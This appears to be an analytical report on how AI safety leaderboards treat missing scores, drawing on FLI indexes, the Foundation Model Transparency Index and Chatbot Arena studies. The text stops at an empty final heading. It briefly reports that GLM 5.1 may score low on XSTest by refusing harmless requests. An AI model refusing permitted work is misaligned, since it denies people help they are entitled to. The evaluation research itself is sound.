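Whether to penalize a missing score, leave it blank or estimate it depends mostly on why it is missing. If most scores are missing because developers hid bad results, a penalty is a roughly fair estimate. If most are missing because evaluators ran out of time, the missing scores should be similar to the others, so estimating them is reasonable. One argument for leaving the gaps blank is that outsiders rarely know why a score is missing.

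Suppose a share q of the gaps on a test hide results that are d points worse than the test's average, and the other gaps hide typical results. The missing scores are then worse than average by:

q × d

On Agent Red Teaming, the seven tested models average 71.67 and the three worst average 90.64. Qwen's result is missing. It would rank sixth with an average score and drop to seventh with a score above 79.8. If some share of missing results like this one would match the average of the three worst models, and the rest would match the overall average, Qwen's expected score would put it seventh only if that share were more than about 43%. This estimate is calculated from the published figures and ignores Qwen's other scores.

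No published study seems to have measured q for a safety leaderboard. The evidence consists of individual cases, counts of where the gaps are, and a few later test results.

### Gaps that developers control

A developer can prevent most outside testing by not releasing a model widely. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. The benchmark results under Anthropic's name in the July 2026 index are for a different model, Claude Opus 4.7.

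We can learn something about a model's capabilities from this kind of gap, but not that the model would score badly, as a penalty implies. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it can do, while a benchmark such as HarmBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Mythos might refuse them more or less reliably than Opus 4.7. Ordinary customers also have less need for a public score for a model they can't use, although anyone deciding whether to release it more widely would want one.

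Governments can restrict access too. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, in June 2026. FLI reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension within days on national security grounds. An evaluator still testing the model could have lost access without Anthropic choosing to withdraw it.

#### Meta's Muse Spark

Muse Spark has no result on any of the four benchmarks in the July index, and FLI doesn't give a reason. Two of the benchmarks come from Stanford, one from CAIS and one from the TrustLLM project. The three groups are unlikely to have all left out the same model for unrelated reasons.

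Muse Spark's age doesn't explain the gap. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026, and FLI collected the benchmark results between 14 and 31 May. FLI chose its companies using rankings from 11 April. DeepSeek released V4 after that choice, but all four tables include DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 was probably newer than Muse Spark too, because Meta compared Muse Spark with GPT-5.4 at launch.

Limited access is a better explanation. Evaluators normally test a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it thousands of prompts. *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as offering only "a private API preview to select users". Anyone could download Meta's earlier models and run them on their own computers, but Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark was more closed than even the paid models of Meta's rivals. Muse Spark's predecessor, Llama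 4 Maverick, had a HELM Safety score in the winter index.

Anyone with a Facebook or Instagram login could use Muse Spark on Meta's website. But typing in AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts would be impractical, and the website gives the model extra tools, so the results might not be comparable with those from an API.

At least one outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, managed to test Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* reports that the model scored 52 and came fourth on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks of economically useful tasks. The article compares Muse Spark with GPT-5.4, so the test probably took place while the API was still private.

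Meta could therefore give evaluators access when it wanted to. It may have refused the safety evaluators, or they may never have asked, and there is no public record of which happened. Of the two, only a refusal would be a good reason to penalize Meta.

Muse Spark has had some safety testing, even though its results are marked "not available." Meta published its own safety and preparedness report on the model, which FLI links to in its evidence. Meta has since opened its API as a public preview, which should now make testing easier for outside evaluators. But the preview offers Muse Spark 1.3, so its scores would only be a substitute for those of the April model.

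#### Tests that developers can choose to join

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether AI systems respond safely to prompts about dangerous or illegal activities. For the first published results, MLCommons picked the four vendors of greatest public interest: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also gave priority to one vendor for each language it planned to cover, and added an older open model from a non-profit as a control. Companies that sponsored the project could choose whether to be included, according to *AILuminate* (2025). According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the organization worked with the selected vendors to pick one cutting-edge model and one cheaper or more accessible model.

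A sponsor that expected a poor result could therefore have stayed out, and readers couldn't have distinguished it from a company nobody had invited. Developers can also estimate their results beforehand with the online practice test, which MLCommons says uses the same private evaluator as the official test. MLCommons encourages developers to submit their systems for official testing and publication after they have practiced.

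Practice tests let developers fix problems before release, but a developer that gets a bad practice result can also avoid the official test. There is no evidence that any company has done this. The option may matter less now, because MLCommons later announced a policy on which systems it will include and wants to cover as many as possible.

#### Publishing the best of several results

The best evidence of developers choosing among their results comes from Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena and now called Arena), a leaderboard that doesn't measure safety. Its users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

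They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site in early 2025 to look for models that developers were testing privately. They found 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. The Arena did not require developers to publish all these models' scores, so a developer could test many versions and publish only the best score.

This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured score includes some luck. If s₁ to s_N are the measured scores of N equally good versions, then for two or more versions:

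E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

If the noise in scores is normally distributed, the best of two identical versions will score on average 0.56 standard deviations above its true level, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of 27 about 2.0. Meta's versions presumably differed, so choosing the highest scorer would have selected for real improvements as well as luck.

Singh and colleagues checked this on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so luck can easily explain the difference, but a developer could still have published only the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

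The team discloses that several of its members work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team also couldn't see the final scores of other companies' private models, so it doesn't know how much Meta or Google gained.

The study shows that large developers test many versions privately when the rules allow it, but not that any of them hid a bad safety result. Its findings are still a problem for the penalty view, because choosing which version to list leaves no blank to penalize. The leaderboard has a complete row for the version the developer chose and no sign of the others.

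### Gaps that evaluators control

The winter index lacked HELM Safety scores for GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, probably because of which models Stanford chose to test. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, charts HELM Safety scores for GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 235B, the same models that FLI used as stand-ins on AIR-Bench. The chart also includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were too new for the winter index, but not GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max.

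Stanford therefore seems to have kept adding new models without testing these two. The chart may not list every result, and the reason for the choice isn't public. But Stanford had tested other models from both companies, so Z.ai and Alibaba probably weren't avoiding the benchmark altogether.

Evaluators tend to test the models that people use most. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that outside researchers evaluated American models most often, followed by Chinese ones, which it attributes mainly to popularity. MLCommons chose its first vendors by public interest. FLI starts from the Arena's rankings but also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for another edition when DeepSeek had no model in the top ten.

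A model missing because few people use it isn't necessarily less safe than the others. Popularity is also at least partly visible, so an analyst can compare tested and untested models that are about equally popular. This comparison is less reliable if the measure of popularity is distorted. If private testing inflates some Arena scores, as Singh and colleagues argue, the inflated scores could also affect which companies are included in FLI's index.

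Evaluators can also stop collecting results for a model they have already tested. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had quietly retired 205 of its 243 public models by including them in almost no new comparisons, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the quietly retired models, 64% had openly available weights or were fully open source. Their scores are less reliable because they come from comparisons with older models, and the Arena doesn't warn readers about this.

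Some gaps have nothing to do with any particular model. *AILuminate* reports that MLCommons had planned to include French in the first AILuminate results but postponed it late in the process. Every model therefore lacked a French score, so the gap didn't favor any of them. An evaluator can create a similar gap by dropping a whole test to save money, but one that saves money by testing fewer models will probably drop the less popular ones.

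Evaluators sometimes have results but don't name the models that produced them. In a trial version of AILuminate's jailbreak test, nearly every system scored lower when testers tried to get round its safeguards, in some cases by a full grade or more. But Stanford HAI's chart of these results identifies the models only by number, because the test is still in beta, so readers can't use the scores to fill in any company's missing results.

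### Gaps that come from the test

A model can take a test and still have no usable score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero on BBQ is probably an example. HELM Safety's developers had to change judges because Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to rate harmful answers.

A model may also lack a score because it was tested only with safety filters, which are separate software that blocks dangerous prompts or answers. Adding filters can change how the whole system works, and MLCommons treats a system changed in this way as a different one to test. Stanford HAI reports two lists of AILuminate results, one for systems with outside filters and one for models that MLCommons could test without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in the filtered list and Microsoft's Phi 4 is in the unfiltered one. Both are rated "very good", but the ratings aren't directly comparable. Claude's missing unfiltered score is a result of how MLCommons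 tested it, not a sign that the model itself is unsafe.

Some risks have no good test. Several developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues complained about this, and one said of bias that "there are no evals for them". Such gaps affect all developers, so they are a poor reason to rank one below another.

### Where the gaps are

Three large surveys found that gaps are much more common for safety and other social effects than for other subjects. This suggests that the gaps are not mostly accidents, since accidental gaps should be about equally common across subjects.

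For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with little human help. They checked 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, and found nothing for 227. The number is 198 in a University of Cambridge news story from February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. It isn't clear why the figures differ, but the difference has little effect on the pattern below. The second row comes from subtracting figures in the paper.

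| Type of field | Number of fields | No public information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, evaluation and impact | 240 | 135 | 56% |
| Everything else | 1,110 | 92 | 8% |

Information was missing from 44% of the safety fields for chat agents, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 66% for business agents. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one.

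These figures measure what companies publish, since the team didn't test the agents. A blank could mean that the developer tested its agent privately. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but 23% responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

Developers' own reports on new models have similar gaps. Stanford HAI checked which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. By a count of the ticks in its tables, developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only 5 of 63 safety results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI cautions that the companies do test for safety internally but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare.

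The third survey, by Reuel and colleagues, covers bias, privacy, environmental impact and four other social effects, but not dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The team examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with few details about the method, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret.

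Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The difference held for all seven subjects in the team's statistical model. Some of it probably comes from how the team collected sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias was included because it had evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report was included whether or not it mentioned bias.

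#### What developers say about the gaps

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. Some gave practical reasons for missing results, such as a lack of staff or of good methods. Others gave commercial reasons. One person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

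The strongest evidence of deliberate silence comes from reporting on energy use and emissions, which fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported these figures before, so a lack of methods can't be the whole explanation. One interviewee's explanation was that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". This is the kind of informative gap that the penalty view is based on, but we can't tell from ten anonymous interviews how common it is, and companies may treat emissions differently from jailbreak tests.

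Penalizing models for missing results assumes that they would score worse than tested ones, but the three surveys show only which subjects developers neglect. A company could skip safety benchmarks because its customers don't ask about them, even if its models would do well.

#### Whether companies that report less do worse

A rough check is possible for six developers. The table below compares their HELM Safety averages from the Future of Life Institute's July index with how much detail they gave about sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, in the sample used by Reuel and colleagues.

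| Developer | Detail of own reports on sensitive content (0 to 3) | HELM Safety average |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Developers that reported more tended to have safer models, almost entirely because of Mistral, which is last in both columns. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.49 with Mistral and 0.10 without it (calculated from the published figures). Anthropic and OpenAI have by far the best safety scores, but they reported slightly less than Z.ai.

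Six developers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the reports cover several older models from each company rather than the ones Stanford tested in 2026. Still, the comparison gives little evidence that a lack of reporting reliably predicts a bad score.

### What later tests showed

Stanford later tested newer models from both companies with gaps in the winter index, which allows a more direct check. In the July index, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview averaged 0.98 on HELM Safety, the best of the eight tested models. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 averaged 0.81 and came sixth.

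A reader who assumed the worst in December would have been wrong about Alibaba and partly right about Z.ai. The six models with winter scores averaged 0.91. As an estimate for both companies, that figure would have been 0.07 too low for Alibaba and 0.10 too high for Z.ai, which is about right on average but not very accurate for either.

In the winter, FLI tested substitute models for Alibaba and Z.ai on AIR-Bench. By July, Alibaba's score had risen from 0.79 to 0.86 and Z.ai's from 0.55 to 0.94, the best in the table. Between the same two editions, xAI's score rose by 0.37 and DeepSeek's by 0.30, although FLI used their flagship models both times. The new models may be much better at refusing the kinds of request that AIR-Bench contains, so Z.ai's rise doesn't necessarily mean that the substitute, GLM-4.5-Air, had made it look much less safe than it was.

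GLM 5.1's results also depend heavily on the test. It came first on AIR-Bench but had the lowest score of the eight models on two parts of HELM Safety, SimpleSafetyTests (0.81) and XSTest (0.46). Models lose points on XSTest for refusing harmless requests, so GLM 5.1's low score there may be partly because it refuses too much. That wouldn't explain its low score on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of requests that a model should refuse.

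These two cases prove little about missing scores in general. One later score was high and the other was fairly low, but neither is for a model whose score was missing. Z.ai and Alibaba had months to improve their models and may have trained them differently. Nobody has published the HELM Safety scores for GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max that were missing from the winter table.

The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only companies whose later models Stanford was able to test and leave out any developer that kept refusing access. If the least safe models stay untested, later results will understate how likely an untested model is to be unsafe.

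### A study that could settle the question

A better study would run the missing tests on the same models that had the gaps. The researchers would need to:

- draw a random sample of missing entries from several leaderboards, so that they don't study only the convenient ones;
- find out who caused each gap before they see any results;
- test the exact version of the model that the leaderboard named;
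- compare each score with those of tested models of similar capability and age.

The results would give an average score difference for each reason models went untested. If models whose developers refused access scored much worse than similar tested models, but models that evaluators skipped did not, leaderboards should penalize only refusals.

The study would have to be fairly large. The eight HELM Safety averages in the July index have a standard deviation of about 0.11. With that much variation, researchers would need about 70 untested and 70 tested models for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 18 of each. These are minimums, because models from the same developer tend to be similar and so provide less information than unrelated ones.

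Access is a harder problem for the study than size. Researchers can easily test models that evaluators skipped, but the study also needs the models that developers withheld. A regulator with the power to demand access could test those, as could outside evaluators working inside the companies.

Some organizations may already have the data for a smaller study. If MLCommons keeps the scores from its online practice test, it could compare the scores of developers that went on to the official test with those of developers that didn't, without naming any of them. The Arena could do the same with the private models that developers never released. Either comparison would show whether developers tend to withhold their worse results, and how much the missing scores differ from the published ones.

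## Whether counting gaps against developers brings more testing

Penalizing missing results could be unfair to some developers and still be worthwhile if it got more models tested. The FLI index (four editions since December 2024) and the Foundation Model Transparency Index (three since October 2023) have penalized missing information for long enough to provide some evidence. That evidence is only indirect, because both mainly penalize companies for withholding information.

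### Who answered FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with an explicit penalty in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company didn't engage with its survey. Only xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) answered the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta instead pointed FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project.

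Later editions list participation as one of several indicators of how openly a company shares information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) received three survey responses for its July 2025 edition. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in the December edition "for the first time". This must mean that the total reached five for the first time, because xAI, one of the five, had answered both earlier surveys.

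| Edition | Companies assessed | Companies that answered | How silence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 2 (xAI, Z.ai) | One grade step off the transparency grade |
| July 2025 | 7 | 3 (OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai) | One of 6 indicators in its domain |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 (including xAI) | One of 10 indicators in its domain |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai) | One of 10 indicators in its domain |

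The July 2026 edition is still the latest one on the Future of Life Institute's website.

The share of companies that answered rose from 33% to 63%, then slipped to 56% because FLI added Mistral, which didn't answer. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "we reached out many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, while Mistral thought the index didn't suit its approach to developing models. All six companies from the first edition are still in the index, and five of them answered in 2026, compared with two in 2024.

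The penalty doesn't explain this well, because participation was lowest in the edition with the explicit penalty. If companies learned of the penalty only when FLI published the results, it couldn't have influenced them until the following edition. By then FLI had also cut the survey from 85 questions to 33, which made it much easier to answer.

The penalty was also small. A grade step is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points in one of six domains, which is at most about 0.07 points overall if the domains count equally. The closest two companies in the first edition were 0.10 points apart, so answering could not have moved any company up a place (calculated from the published figures).

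OpenAI's change of mind is the best evidence that the penalty has an effect. It answered the survey seven months after declining to support the project, and the Future of Life Institute praised it for having "engaged comprehensively". But OpenAI has not publicly linked the change to the penalty, and it may have answered because the survey was shorter or because it hoped for praise.

xAI did the opposite. It answered the first three surveys and ignored the fourth, although by then it had every reason to know that silence would count against it. Its grade for Information Sharing fell from a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a D in 2026, a loss of one point on FLI's scale. The survey is unlikely to explain all of that, since Z.ai did answer and still fell from a C- to a D.

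Even if xAI lost the full point for not answering the survey, answering would have raised its overall score by only 0.17, to about 0.82. xAI would still have been in seventh place, just behind Alibaba at 0.87, although its overall grade might have risen from F to D-. A company that cares about its rank therefore had little to gain from answering.

#### Answers without tests

More survey answers don't necessarily mean more testing. In the first edition, the two companies that answered were the two for which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no jailbreak results. xAI scored 0 for Risk Assessment in the same edition because it hadn't published any substantial tests of its models before release. Anthropic, which had only referred FLI to public material, had the highest Risk Assessment score of the six companies.

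Z.ai answered the panel's questions in July 2025 and July 2026 and got an F for Risk Assessment both times. The panel may have learned more about its practices from the answers, but there is no sign that taking part led Z.ai to test more thoroughly. A scorecard meant to increase testing would have to penalize developers for missing tests.

### Three editions of the transparency index

Since it began, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has given companies no points for items they haven't disclosed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) stated that one aim was to encourage developers to share more information. Wan and colleagues report that average scores rose sharply in the second edition and fell almost as sharply in the third.

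| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that sent a report | Average score | Top score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None (the team gathered public information) | 37 | 54 | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 | 85 | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 40.69 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The rule for undisclosed items was the same in all three years, so a change in the penalty can't explain either movement. The main change in 2024 was that the team asked companies to fill in reports instead of searching for the information itself. The companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those indicators earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each got about half of their points from new information.

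The index clearly got companies to disclose new information. It is less clear whether they did so to avoid low scores or because they were asked to fill in a form. The 2023 scores may have helped by showing companies how poorly they compared with their rivals. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) cautiously credits the index "in tandem with other interventions", and the figures can support that claim.

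#### Why the average fell in 2025

Nearly half of the 17-point drop came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI to the index, all of which scored below its average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49 (calculated from the published figures).

The indicators were also harder to satisfy in 2025. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Only nine indicators were unchanged, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a company disclosed less, although Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they previously published.

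The share of contacted companies that sent reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All nine companies that appeared in both editions sent reports in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025, so the index team compiled reports for them.

| Company | Sent its own report in 2025 | Change in score from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
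| Amazon | Yes | −2 |
| Anthropic | No | −5 |
| Google | Yes | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | −14 |
| Meta | Yes | −29 |
| Mistral | No | −37 |

Whether a company sent a report doesn't explain these changes well. Anthropic lost only 5 points without sending one, while Meta sent one and lost 29. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher on average, but they may be the ones that care most about transparency.

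#### What happened when companies saw their gaps

The 2025 edition allows a better comparison, between companies' scores before and after they responded. Wan and colleagues sent provisional scores to all 13 companies, including the six that hadn't sent reports, and gave them a week to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators. Their average score rose by 9.71 points, from about 31 to 40.69, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

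The companies, the indicators and the scoring rule all stayed the same, so they can't explain the increase. Some of the increase came from correcting the team's mistakes, not from new disclosure. The team also had no comparison group of companies that it left uninformed. Even so, this is the most direct evidence in either index that companies will fill gaps when a publisher points them out before publication. It supports giving developers notice of missing safety results, whether or not a penalty follows.

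#### What the team thinks drives disclosure

Wan and colleagues doubt that general pressure on the industry explains much. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14 in the same year, so they conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

The team does see signs that companies want to avoid the bottom of the table. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. The team suggests that these companies have a reason to avoid a very low score but little reason to aim for a high one.

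If this is right, a penalty might get large developers to run a basic set of safety tests but do little to make them test beyond that. A penalty also seems to have less effect on companies already at the bottom of the ranking. xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place, sent no reports.

### Evidence from the laboratory

A disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin helps explain how a penalty could work. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a partner or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The partner then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the partner earned more when it was accurate.

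Players in the experiment hid more numbers when they expected their partners to be too trusting of players who stayed silent, and many partners were. This suggests that developers would reveal more of their middling results if a leaderboard filled empty cells with bad scores, because an empty cell would no longer look better than a middling result. But every player already had a number, whereas a developer may have to pay for a test to get one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that penalties would lead developers to publish existing results than that they would lead them to run new tests.

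### Other reasons companies might disclose more

New laws may explain some of the disclosure that publishers would like to credit to their scorecards. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company that has to assemble this information for a regulator can answer a survey with little extra work. However, xAI updated its framework and still skipped the survey.

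Customers are another possible influence. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and business customers may ask more questions before they buy. Press and political attention could also matter. The first edition of the index received press coverage and influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act before companies wrote their 2024 reports. We can't separate the effect of the low scores from that of this attention, although the attention was partly a result of the scores.

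The effort required may also affect whether companies participate. Participation in FLI's survey rose when FLI shortened it. The transparency index replaced or changed 91 of its 100 indicators, and its participation fell. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

But effort can't be the whole explanation. In the spring of 2025, Google and Meta completed reports on all 100 indicators for the transparency index but didn't answer FLI's 33 questions. xAI did the reverse. Some companies evidently care who is asking, or what the questions are about. FLI campaigns on AI policy and asks about subjects such as whistleblowing, so a company may see its survey differently from a request by university researchers.

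Anthropic responded to neither group that spring. It still received the best overall grade in FLI's July 2025 index and an A- for Information Sharing. A company that already publishes a lot can lose very little by ignoring a survey.

### Easy tests and withdrawals

A penalty can also change which tests developers run. If a scorecard counts only whether a cell is filled, the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to run an undemanding test or report a vague result. Companies could earn credit this way in the transparency index, as the "text generation" example shows, until the team made the indicator stricter.

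Companies also disclose the items that benefit them or have little downside. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their models, but only four published risk evaluations. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which readers need to know to judge whether a good score is real.

Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while published risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. A developer that fears legal liability may prefer a zero on a leaderboard to a published result that a court could use against it. The penalty would change that decision only if avoiding it mattered more to the developer than the legal protection of not publishing.

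The other risk is that companies stop taking part. Microsoft and Stability AI sent reports for the 2024 transparency index. In 2025, Microsoft declined to take part and Stability AI didn't reply, and neither received a score. Anthropic and Mistral didn't send reports either, but the index team scored them anyway. A company that didn't send a report therefore avoided a score only if the team chose not to assess it.

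Companies that decline to take part don't always have a convincing reason. One told the team that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, even though such companies took the top three places. A publisher can limit withdrawals by assessing important developers with or without their help. This is easier for transparency assessments, which use public evidence, than for safety tests, which require access to the model.

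### How to find out whether penalties work

To measure the effect of a penalty, a publisher would need to change how it scores gaps while keeping the tests the same. FLI has turned its fixed penalty into an ordinary indicator, but it also shortened the survey and added companies, so readers can't tell from its figures what effect the rule change had.

One option is to apply the new rule to only some companies, chosen at random. There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine. If all four penalized companies filled their gaps and none of the other five did, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 126. But if three of the four and one of the other five filled their gaps, a result at least that favorable would happen by chance about 17% of the time. An experiment this small could detect only a very large effect, and companies would reasonably object to being ranked under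 different rules.

It would be better to vary the rule by test. The publisher would announce that gaps on a random half of the tests will count as the worst possible score, and that gaps on the others will carry no penalty. Every developer would face the same rules. The estimated effect would be:

(change in coverage on penalized tests) − (change in coverage on the other tests)

If coverage rose by 50 percentage points on the penalized tests and by 20 on the others, the difference would be 30 points. Subtracting the change on the other tests removes the influence of new laws, press attention and anything else that affects both groups equally.

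The 30 points could still overstate the benefit, because developers might run the penalized tests instead of tests that carry no penalty. The publisher should therefore check whether total coverage rose. That calculation would need to include developers that withdrew and count their results as missing, because leaving them out would make coverage look better. The publisher should also set the version of each test and its running conditions in advance, so that developers can't satisfy the rule with an easier version or easier conditions.

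The CAIS table would be a poor place to try counting gaps against developers, because CAIS runs the tests itself and all but one of the gaps are for Muse Spark. Developers could fill many more gaps in a scorecard compiled from their own reports. By Stanford HAI's count, for example, they could have supplied 58 more safety results than they did.

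## What a scorecard should report about its coverage

Readers can judge the effect of any rule for missing results only if they know where the gaps are and how the publisher treated them. Readers of the July tables from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have to work this out themselves. They have to recalculate Qwen's average to discover that it covers five tests instead of six, and the tables don't explain why the sixth is missing.

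### What existing standards require

The most useful standard is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced for people who build indexes that compare countries. A composite indicator combines several measures into one number, as CAIS does when it averages six tests.

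The OECD says that "consideration should be given to different approaches for imputing missing values". Builders should then check whether the results hold up when they change choices such as the imputation method, the weights and the set of indicators. The OECD also recommends documenting each phase of the work when it ends. Under these rules, a publisher could use any of the methods for handling Qwen's missing score, provided it tried more than one and documented the choice.

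The OECD also advises builders to consider proxy variables when data are scarce. A substitute model is a kind of proxy, so FLI's use of stand-ins for Alibaba and Z.ai in the winter AIR-Bench table would have been acceptable if FLI had explained it. Builders should also examine extreme values, which "can become unintended benchmarks". Following that advice would have meant investigating Gemini's score of 0.00 on BBQ.

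Guidance for AI is newer and less settled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial public draft of AI 800-2, which describes voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and one of its three sections covers analyzing and reporting results. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version.

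The NIST center behind the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has also moved on to other kinds of tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated November, invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

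*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that builds on AI 800-2, has more specific rules. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Kenya. Under the guide, evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the provider that served the model, and the settings. For failed tests, it calls for failure modes to be "categorised systematically so that patterns can be tracked across runs", and its examples are misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals.

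The network also recommends running a small trial before the full test and comparing scores with those that the developer or others have published. Evaluators should investigate large discrepancies. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, even a comparison with the previous model's BBQ score would have signaled a problem.

But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes most safety tests, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards, automated refusal tests, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Of the six CAIS tests, only the one for miscalibration is clearly within its scope. The network expects evaluators to compare models, since it asks them to score every model by the same criteria, but it gives no rule for a table in which one model has no result.

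#### Standards for one report or one run

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares the scope of its own system for documenting evaluations with that of 15 existing standards and tools. One of these, STREAM, is a standard for how developers describe evaluations in the reports they release with their models. According to the paper, STREAM partly covers what a report should contain but has no format for data from test runs. A developer can therefore use STREAM to describe one model's results better without making them comparable with another model's.

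Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository for evaluation results, has fields for the prompt template, the temperature and other settings, and for whether the developer or an outsider did the evaluation. These fields make it easier to tell whether two scores are comparable. But each record describes a run of a test, so a test that nobody ran has no record.

*Evaluation Cards* applies its system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, using run data from the Every Eval Ever repository. Those models and benchmarks form nearly 3.7 million possible pairs, of which at most 2.8% have a result. Most of the missing results don't matter, since nobody needs an old chat model's score on every new coding test. The repository can't identify the ones that do matter, because that depends on which models and benchmarks someone wants to compare.

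The same data show why publishers should be careful about filling a gap with a score from elsewhere. Of the pairs with any result, 98.2% had results from only one party, so there is usually no second source. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### What the law makes developers publish

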